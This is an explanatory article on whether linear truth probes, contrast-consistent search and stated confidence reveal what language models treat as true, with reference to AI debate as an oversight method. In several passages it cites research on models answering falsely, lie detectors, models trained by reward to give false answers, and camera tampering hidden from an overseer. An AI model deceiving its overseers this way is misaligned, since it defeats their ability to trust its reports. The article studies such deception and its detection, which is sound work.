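# Truth probes and stated answers as evidence about disputed claims

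## Two ways to learn what a model makes of a claim

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is. We can find out whether a model treats a factual claim as true by asking it, or by using a probe on the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes the claim. A probe is a small classifier that turns those numbers into an estimate of whether the claim is true. The two methods can give different results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that stated a confidence of 90 in a wrong answer, although a probe on the internal numbers of such models produced estimates that matched their real accuracy well.

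Suppose two AI systems disagree about the capital of Australia. One answers Sydney and the other answers Canberra. A judge has to settle the dispute without an atlas, as in the many disputes where no such reference exists. The judge can ask a model about the claim, which could be a third system or one of the two disputants, and take its stated answer, meaning whatever it outputs in response. The judge can instead run a probe, but not through a service that returns only text, because it doesn't expose the numbers a probe needs.

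One procedure for such disputes is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be unable to check the answer alone. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a user who receives an argument they could not have produced and cannot tell from reading it whether to accept its conclusion. Irving, Christiano and Amodei conjecture that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. In Go, for example, a novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can count the score once two copies of the program have played the game out. A debate in natural language has no such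 score, so the conjecture has to be tested. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model argue about scientific and technological developments outside the judges' expertise, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Human judges were more accurate after the debate than before it, but weaker AI judges mostly did not improve.

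Irving's debaters choose their own answers. Carro and colleagues instead assigned each debater a side, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had done. A debater with an assigned side argues for that side regardless of what it would otherwise answer, so its speeches don't show its stated answer. A judge who wants that answer has to ask the model separately, without assigning it a side.

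### Forms of stated answer

The simplest form of stated answer is a verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) prompted models to label each statement "true" or "false", or "no verdict" if they could not reach one, and to output nothing else. A verdict is easy to read, but it doesn't distinguish near certainty from a slight leaning.

The judge can get a finer reading if the probabilities behind the model's next word are visible. Suppose a model is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.10, with the other 0.60 spread over openings such as "Well" or "The" (the numbers are invented). The normalised yes/no probability is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two, which here is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

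P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when the prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and a query whether that answer is true or false. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the proposed answer is "Sydney", a well-informed model should give a low value. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models grade their own answers this way, but noted that the models had no way to tell their own words from a third party's. The judge can therefore insert either disputant's answer. In the same experiments, P(True) was better calibrated (closer to the models' actual success rates) when the prompt included worked examples than when it had none.

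*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) defines verbal confidence as a number or category that the model writes out on request. In an early example from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a model asked for 952 − 55 answers 897 and adds "61%" or "Medium". A more recent prompt, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), offers ten categories from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Researchers can measure verbal confidence from text alone, even when the model's probabilities are hidden. However, it can change with the wording of the request, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes from earlier work.

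The probability a model assigns to the words of its answer mixes uncertainty about the claim with uncertainty about how to phrase it. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Canberra as the capital, but split it among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The city of Canberra", so that each phrasing looks unlikely. Lin and colleagues turned to verbal confidence partly for this reason. Researchers who compare verbal confidence with word probabilities have reached opposite conclusions about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on how one measures, even on identical answers. So when someone reports that a probe beat "the model's answer", the result may depend on which form of answer they used.

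### Hidden states and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven models, the smallest with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector and the largest with 48 layers and longer vectors. For the Sydney claim, the judge feeds the sentence to the model and takes the hidden state at the last token from one chosen layer. In the larger models tested in the paper, the best layer was roughly halfway to three-quarters of the way up the stack.

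A common kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the squeezing function. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states. If true claims tend to lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. They find the weights from example claims, either with labels (a supervised probe) or without them.

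A score of 0.8 from this formula is not yet an 80% probability. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that rescaling a number to between 0 and 1 does not make it a degree of belief. It helps to measure ranking and calibration separately.

AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random true claim above a random false one. If three true claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true claim scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the method tends to rank false claims above true ones. Halving all five scores would not change AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

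Scores are calibrated if 70% of the claims that get 0.7 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other value. To compute the expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A bin of answers with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.3. Good ranking is enough for a judge who only wants to know which of two rival claims scores higher, but a judge who has to weigh a score of 0.8 against a witness, a document or a debater's argument also needs calibration.

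Most published probe results are teacher-forced, which means that researchers measured them on text they supplied, not text the model wrote. For example, a researcher might feed in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and score the last token, rather than score a paragraph the model wrote about Australia. Cho and colleagues consider the supplied sentence the right setting for asking whether a model encodes correctness at all, but they do not claim that their results carry over to free text, where someone must first decide which of the model's sentences are correct. A debate falls between the two. The debaters' claims are supplied text for any third model that reads them, but unlike a bare test sentence, they come with several hundred words of advocacy.

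### Three kinds of disputed claim

Some disputes concern checkable facts on which two models differ, and *Fact-check?* (2026) provides real examples. It sampled 600 verdicts on social-media posts by Grok, the chatbot on X, and had Perplexity, a rival AI system, judge the central claim of each post. Among the posts that Perplexity could resolve, it confirmed 149 of 177 "true" verdicts and 142 of 178 "false" ones. At least one of the two systems must have been wrong on each of the remaining 64 claims. A reading is correct here if it matches the evidence, which means it should be high for the claim that the record supports and low for its rival. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for the record, because two models can make the same mistake. An earlier comparison of Grok with professional fact-checkers, on a different sample and with an extra category for uncertain claims, found only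 57.9% agreement.

Popular misconceptions can also be checked, but the usual evidence favors the false answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the standard collection, *TruthfulQA*, which has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They wrote 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3, then a leading model, and dropping those it consistently got right. They added the other 380 without that filter. They were targeting "imitative falsehoods", false answers to which a model assigns high probability because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless remark about glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Those models are obsolete, but researchers, including Cho and colleagues, still use the questions.

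A correct reading gives the popular falsehood a low score. TruthfulQA uses a standard of literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though astrologers would accept it. It also counts "No comment" as truthful. A model that never committed to an answer would get a perfect score for truthfulness but be no use to a judge, so the benchmark also scores informativeness.

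Some disputed questions are normative or unresolved. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists the solution of a system of equations and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial among the questions one might put to a debate. Substituting the solution into the equations shows who won. The policy question has no such test, partly because the answer depends on how much weight each person's benefit gets. A probe reading close to 0 or 1 on such a question would indicate unjustified certainty, and the nearest thing to a correct reading is one that favors neither answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore built a probe with a third output, "neither", for claims where the model's information supports neither the statement nor its negation. A probe with only true and false outputs might return 0.5, but that could mean either that the model's information is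 balanced or that the probe cannot detect which side it supports.

An open conjecture in mathematics is different, since it is true or false even though nobody knows which. The goal there is a calibrated probability, and one can test calibration only over many such claims, after they have been settled. With a mixed question like immigration, a judge can still separate out the factual parts, such as whether wages fell after a given reform, and treat those as checkable.

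### Four things a reading might track

Suppose the judge feeds "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to a model and the probe returns 0.1. The probe might be tracking whether the claim is true, whether the model represents it as true, whether people commonly believe it, or whether a labeller marked it as true. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that the probe detects falsehood.

The truth is that Australia's capital is Canberra. What the model represents depends on its training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the false sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A model whose training text never mentioned Bissau may hold no information either way, and the same could happen with Canberra in a small enough model. Common belief may be wrong, since many people outside Australia would guess Sydney. A hurried labeller might do the same and mark the claim that Sydney is the capital as true.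 Even careful datasets can contain labelling errors. An outside checker disagreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers on 7% of a sample of 100 questions, though the dataset's creators suspect that some of the errors were the checker's.

So the score of 0.1 counts against the idea that the probe follows popular opinion. It doesn't show whether the probe tracks the truth, the model's representation of the claim, or the label a competent labeller would give, because all three are "false" here. A score of 0.9 would be even harder to interpret. The model might lack the fact, or the probe might follow popular opinion, or it might respond only to how often "Australia" and "Sydney" appear together. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) concede in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that truth probes may track a statement's coherence or likelihood.

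Separating truth from belief requires claims on which the two differ. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote pairs of statements on matched topics. Both statements in a pair are false today, but people of a past era would have accepted one and rejected the other. Darwin's contemporaries, for example, believed that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Truth stays fixed within each pair while belief varies. *Believe It or Not* (2025) holds truth fixed in another way, by training models on false facts and then applying truth probes to them. If such a model came to represent Sydney as Australia's capital, a probe that gave that claim a high score would accurately reflect the model's representation, even though the claim is false.

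In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if they match its own beliefs. Comparing a probe reading with a stated answer is at best a test of honesty. Such a test is clearly useful when the model has information that its overseer lacks. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a model that predicts what a camera will show may have information that somebody tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks fine. But Evans and colleagues also describe "strategic delusion", in which rewards for stating a falsehood push an honest system into believing it. The probe would then agree with the false answer instead of contradicting it.

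Experiments do not always separate what is true from what the model represents as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently across five samples when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers then drop every question on which that answer is wrong. This suits their aim of catching a model that contradicts a belief it has demonstrated. But on the remaining questions, truth and default belief always coincide, so a probe's success cannot show which of the two it follows.

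Labels raise a similar problem for supervised probes. Cho and colleagues fitted theirs to TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect labels, as is normal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that a probe of this kind may pick up people's labelling choices rather than the model's information. A disputed claim has no agreed label, so the probe's labels come from other claims that somebody had already settled.

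## How a probe is fitted, with and without labels

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected settled claims for a supervised probe by filling in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to make one true and one false statement per city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been mostly true, and a probe could have scored well just by recognising the word. They fed the statements to models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and recorded a hidden state for each, which gave them a list of vectors, each labelled true or false.

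*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why truth might correspond to a direction among those vectors: true statements tend to occur near other true statements in training text, so a model that separates true from false predicts the following words better.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Logistic regression, a common way to fit a probe, uses the formula from the previous section, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. A computer adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the average of the following loss as small as possible over the labelled claims:

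$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A true claim that gets a score of 0.9 contributes a loss of 0.11, while one that gets 0.1 contributes 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. To score a new claim, the judge applies the fitted weights to the claim's hidden state from the same layer and position.

The difference of means needs no such search. Marks and Tegmark average the hidden states of the true claims to get $\mu^+$, average those of the false claims to get $\mu^-$, and subtract:

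$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The score is then $\sigma(\theta \cdot h)$, where $h$ is a hidden state from which they have subtracted the dataset's overall mean.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and truth adds 1 to the first while the topic of the claim adds some amount $t$ to both. False claims then sit at $(t, t)$ and true ones at $(1+t, t)$. If topics are the same on average in both groups, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which is exactly what truth adds. But the weights that best separate true claims from false ones are $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the topic and leaves 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. When topics vary widely, logistic regression ends up close to $(1, -1)$, so it classifies the claims well but doesn't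 recover the direction in which truth changes the hidden state.

Marks and Tegmark can also get the sorting weights from the means, by multiplying by the inverse of a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together within each group:

$$p = \sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}h)$$

In the toy example, this correction tilts $(1, 0)$ towards $(1, -1)$. They prove that for bell-shaped data with the same spread in both groups, the correction gives the same direction as logistic regression. They apply it only when the test claims come from the same dataset as the training claims, because it relies on new claims varying in the same way as the old ones. A disputed claim will rarely fit the template of the training data, so a judge would normally use the plain difference. On new datasets, the plain difference was about as accurate as logistic regression in the larger LLaMA-2 models,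 but less accurate in the smallest, which has 7 billion parameters.

### Which hidden state to read

A prompt of 30 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 1,200 hidden states, most of which are useless for fitting a truth probe. Marks and Tegmark narrowed them down with a procedure called patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two worked examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and recorded the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. Then they replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true, ran the prompt again and saved all the hidden states. Finally, they reran the Chicago prompt, replacing its hidden states with the saved ones, one at a time, to see which replacements moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

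Replacements had a large effect in three places. These were the city's name, where the hidden state probably encodes which city it is, the last word of the statement and its full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to output its answer. Marks and Tegmark took the middle group to carry the truth of the whole statement, and they read layer 15 above the full stop. The last word was a worse place to read because the main variation there was sometimes which word it was, so statements about China clustered together whether they were true or not. The pattern does not always hold, even within one family of models. LLaMA-2-70B showed it for the city statements but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

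A more common way to choose where to probe is to fit a probe in every candidate place and keep the most accurate, which requires knowing the right answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this for attention heads, the components of each layer that move information between word positions. They joined TruthfulQA's questions to its reference answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs, read each head's output at the last token, and fitted a logistic probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, the probes for many heads in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did no better than guessing, while the best, for a head in layer 14, classified 83.3% correctly. A single probe that read all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so a linear probe could extract nearly as much from that one head as from all of them.

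### Contrast-consistent search

People can't label claims that are too hard for them to evaluate, and those are the claims on which a judge most needs help. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to do without labels. They start from questions rather than labelled statements, and complete each question once with "yes" and once with "no":

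- Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes
- Is Sydney the capital of Australia? No

Even someone who knows no geography can tell that exactly one completion in this contrast pair is correct. CCS searches for a direction along which the two completions of every question get opposite scores.

The obvious direction of that kind is useless. One completion ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and a probe that detected the last word would give opposite scores on every pair. Burns and colleagues therefore average the hidden states of all the "yes" completions and subtract this average from each of them, and do the same separately for the "no" completions:

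$$\tilde{h}^+ = h^+ - \mu_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^- = h^- - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

If ending in "yes" raises some number by 5 in every question, the subtraction removes the 5, but some of the effect remains if it varies from question to question. The step also requires a collection of questions, so a judge with a single disputed claim has to take the averages from other questions.

A probe of the usual form then turns the two normalised hidden states into scores $p^+$ and $p^-$. For each pair the loss is

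$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

and the search minimises its average over all pairs. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that gave 0.5 to everything. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises this because it is small only when at least one of the scores is close to 0. It would not be enough alone either, since a probe that gave 0 to everything would bring it to zero. Four cases show how the terms combine:

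| $p^+$ ("yes") | $p^-$ ("no") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Scores of 0.9 for both "yes" and "no" are contradictory and give the highest loss. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9, although they mean opposite things about Sydney. More generally, reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant changes each score $p$ to $1-p$, which leaves the loss unchanged for any pair whose scores add up to 1. So CCS can sort the completions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one. Later work also proved that properties other than truth can satisfy the loss equally well if they flip between the two completions.

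Burns and colleagues run the search from ten random starting points and keep the result with the lowest loss. For a new question, $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ are both estimates that the answer is "yes", and they needn't agree exactly, so the final score is their average:

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right)$$

With $p^+ = 0.8$ and $p^- = 0.3$, this gives 0.75. A score above 0.5 counts as "yes", once someone has determined which direction of the probe means "yes". In their tests, this method was a few percentage points more accurate on average than the models' zero-shot answers.

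The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the verdict therefore depends only on the difference between the two hidden states, $\tilde{h}^+ - \tilde{h}^-$. True and false completions need not form two separate clusters. They also advise against reading the scores as probabilities, because CCS can classify well even when nearly all its scores are close to 0.5.

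### The main axis of variation

If only the differences matter, one can drop the loss and study the differences directly, which Burns and colleagues also tried. For each question, they subtracted the normalised "no" vector from the normalised "yes" vector. They then found the top principal component of these differences, which is the axis along which the differences vary most. Questions that fall on one side of zero on this axis get one answer, and the rest get the other.

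This works if truth is the main source of variation in the differences between paired completions. The completions in a pair are identical apart from the last word. The difference runs from the false completion to the true one when the correct answer is "yes", and the other way when it is "no". Truth therefore separates the differences toward opposite ends of an axis. If another property of the questions spreads the differences out more, the method finds that property instead.

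The principal component classified 70.1% of questions correctly and CCS 71.2%, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Fry and colleagues got 73.1% for the principal component and 71.1% for CCS on a partly different set of models and five datasets. So the CCS loss contributes little to accuracy, and Fry and colleagues attribute the accuracy to the contrast pairs instead. Schouten and Bloem (2025) reached similar accuracy with an exact formula in place of the search, and describe the original two-term loss as only partially understood.

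Methods with similar accuracy can find different directions. Fry and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The directions found by repeated runs of CCS on the same data had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another, but only 0.17 with the principal component. A judge who ran both methods could therefore get conflicting verdicts on a particular claim, even though the methods are similarly accurate overall.

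### Where labels enter an unsupervised method

The clearest case of labels entering an unsupervised method is the choice of a probe's sign, meaning which of its two outputs counts as "true". Burns and colleagues scored every probe with both signs on the test set and kept the better result, so no probe could fall below 50%. In Fry and colleagues' comparison, random directions averaged 63.9%. By symmetry they should average 50%, so the excess presumably comes from using the labels to pick the sign. CCS scored 71.1%, which is less impressive against a baseline of 63.9% than against 50%.

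In principle the sign can come from logic instead. Suppose a probe puts "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in opposite groups. One of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is false, and whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this method but did not use it in their main tests. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. The method works only if the model can evaluate the compound statement. A judge could also find the sign by checking the probe against settled questions, and would need only a few. If the probe is right 71% of the time, one settled question gives the correct sign 71% of the time, and a majority over 25 independent ones gives it about 99% of the time.

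Labels can also guide the choice of layer. Burns and colleagues read the last token in the last layer by default, which requires no labels. But in two of their models, T5 and UnifiedQA, middle layers worked better, and they could see this only by measuring accuracy against labels. UnifiedQA has two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output, and they chose the stack that generally gave the lower CCS loss. That rule uses no labels, but a confident fit can be inaccurate. When Fry and colleagues ran CCS on UnifiedQA with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that the model had seen in training, the encoder's scores looked much more confident than the decoder's, but their accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder's. Fry and colleagues' alternative to the CCS loss averaged 75.6% accuracy, better than CCS, but it has an adjustable setting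 that they tuned with labels.

The least visible use of labels is in building the dataset. Burns and colleagues balanced theirs so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance. One likely reason is the normalisation, which subtracts the average difference across pairs. Suppose truth contributes +1 to a pair's difference when the correct answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". In a balanced set the average is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing and the variance due to truth is 1. If 90% of the answers are "yes", the average is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves +0.2 for most questions and −1.8 for the rest, which reduces the variance to 0.36. If all the answers were "yes", the subtraction would remove truth's contribution completely.

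Someone who collects disputed claims doesn't know how many are true. But when a dispute has two rival answers, they can approximately balance the set without labels by presenting the answers as choice 1 and choice 2 in random order. It is harder to avoid choosing questions because they have clear answers. Burns and colleagues used questions that people had already answered. They note that CCS can succeed only where a supervised probe would also do well, because the model must be able to evaluate the claim and must actually do so as it processes the text.

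### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can be accurate even when what it detects does not affect the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives two reasons. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, or it may detect the property itself in an early layer when no later layer uses it. Suppose the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia while a probe scores that claim at 0.1. If the probe has a good record on similar claims, a judge can still treat the score as evidence against the claim, but the score does not show that the model overrode information that would otherwise have shaped its answer.

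To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers change the hidden states along it and observe what the model does. Marks and Tegmark added their probe directions to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it does a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction fitted to city statements by logistic regression scored 0.13, and the difference of means from the same statements scored 0.77, although the two probes were about equally accurate on the vocabulary statements. The toy example suggests why. Adding $(1, 0)$ to a false claim gives the numbers of the matching true claim. Adding $(0.5, -0.5)$ raises the score that $(1, -1)$ assigns by the same amount, but it also shifts the topic. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions had almost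 the same effect, scoring 0.55 and 0.58.

Li and colleagues found the same ordering when they pushed a model's hidden activity along various directions as it answered TruthfulQA questions. Their score, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, was 30.5% without any push, 31.2% with a random direction, 33.4% with CCS, 34.8% with logistic regression and 42.3% with the difference of means. So a direction that accurately separates true from false may still barely affect the output.

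A large effect doesn't prove that a probe has found a truth direction either. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. On some datasets, these probes were worse than chance at recognising truth. Yet the difference-of-means version had an effect of 0.70 in LLaMA-2-13B, nearly as large as that of the direction from the city statements. Marks and Tegmark suspect that it worked because true translations are also the probable ones.

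Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined the components of a single truth direction. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to answer factual questions falsely, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a sum of many simpler components. They ranked the components by how strongly the truth probe weighted them, and then by how much they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing components that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The difference was smaller on statements not used for the rankings, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The changes did not make the model more truthful. In one test,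 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) examined 25 cases in which Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model, repeated a falsehood from its prompt even though the correct word was detectable in its hidden states. Erasing a direction tied to the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases, while erasing the direction of a truth probe with 77% accuracy restored it in none. The second result is weaker evidence against the probe than it sounds. A general direction for true against false does not specify which word is correct, so there was little reason to expect that erasing it would restore the correct word.

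In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly from a model that had learned through reward training to answer falsely in certain contexts. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at any of the strengths tried. In the main series, the pushes were small, at most 8.6% of the typical length of a hidden state. The model already gave no truthful answers in those contexts, so the experiment could not have detected a push that made it less truthful.

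## Accuracy tests on claims with known answers

A probe can help a judge if it separates true claims from false ones better than the model's own answers do, even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. Researchers test this on claims whose answers they already know. Burns and colleagues ran an early comparison when they introduced CCS, with six models and ten datasets. Many of the datasets look nothing like a factual dispute, such as those where the task was to decide whether a review was positive or which topic a news article belonged to. The researchers took up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, fitted CCS to 60% of them and tested it on the rest, using about nine prompts per dataset.

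The zero-shot answer was the label to which the model assigned a higher probability. Models often favour one label whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues also tested a corrected version, moving the threshold until each label was chosen half the time. The averages below exclude the model T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
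|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answer | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Zero-shot answer, corrected | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS beat the raw answers by 8.4 points, but correcting the answers' lean removed about half of that gap. Most of the rest came from one model, T5, where CCS scored 71.5% and the corrected answers scored 58.8%. Without T5, CCS's average lead over the corrected answers is under 2 points. CCS also had an advantage because its sign was chosen using the test labels. The supervised probe scored much higher, but it had learned from labelled examples of the same task.

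They then tried to mislead the models by putting a list of wrongly answered questions before the real one. A model that continues the pattern will answer wrongly even if it has the information to answer correctly. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's corrected answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This matters for debate, where a judge model also reads false statements before it answers. But the result comes from one model, and a list of wrong answers is easier to recognize as misleading than a case argued by a capable opponent.

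Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected factual statements labeled true or false on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on hidden states from all but one topic and tested it on the remaining topic. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model, and it was more accurate than the same models' answers to prompts with a few worked examples.

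### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

More recent tests suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of claim. Cho and colleagues trained supervised probes on the right and wrong reference answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer falsely. They used eleven models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, and tested each probe on questions left out of its training data. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. On four of the models they also ran other methods, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

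| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

This test alone would suggest that a judge should nearly always prefer the probe. But Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen2-7B on three other datasets: SciQ (science questions), FEVER (claims for fact-checking) and CommonsenseQA. They used a simpler probe, which measures whether a hidden state is closer to the average of the correct answers or of the incorrect ones. This probe performs about as well as logistic regression.

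| Dataset | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

On ordinary questions, then, asking the model works nearly as well as probing it, and on CommonsenseQA slightly better.

P(True) fails on common misconceptions because it comes from the same output probabilities as the model's answers. If people have repeated a falsehood so often that the model gives it a high probability as an answer, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, the same familiarity can raise the probability of "true" when the model is asked whether that answer is correct. The model's errors therefore get high scores, and P(True) can't rank them below the correct answers. The wrong options in a science quiz have seldom been repeated so often, so the model is usually most confident there when it is right. Semantic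 entropy fails on misconceptions for a related reason, because a model that gives the same popular falsehood five times out of five looks certain.

A supervised probe fitted to TruthfulQA has a large advantage here, because its training data include hundreds of misconceptions that people have labelled as false. The probe can learn whatever separates a popular falsehood from its correction. This might be a representation of truth, or something narrower, such as a representation of "this is a well-known myth", which a model could learn from articles that debunk myths. Either could help a judge who suspects that a disputed claim is a misconception, but only a representation of truth would help with other kinds of claim.

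Cho and colleagues give two P(True) figures for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, 0.64 in the main comparison and 0.48 in the comparison across datasets, both far below the probe's. The second run used 500 items per dataset and one prompt template throughout, so a different sample or prompt wording may explain the discrepancy. Cho and colleagues describe 0.48 as below chance and infer that the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong on these questions. But with 500 items, 0.48 is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing, and 0.64 is above chance. It is safer to conclude that P(True) is weak or useless on misconceptions.

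Cho and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples used to train the probe on Qwen2-7B. With 10 examples, the probe scored 0.64, no better than the higher of the two P(True) figures. It scored 0.78 with 25 examples, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400, so a few dozen labels are enough for it to beat P(True). CCS, which fits its direction without labels, scored 0.80 on the same model. This suggests that, at least in the two larger models, a good part of the gap comes from information in the hidden states that P(True) does not capture. In the GPT-2 models, CCS scored close to chance.

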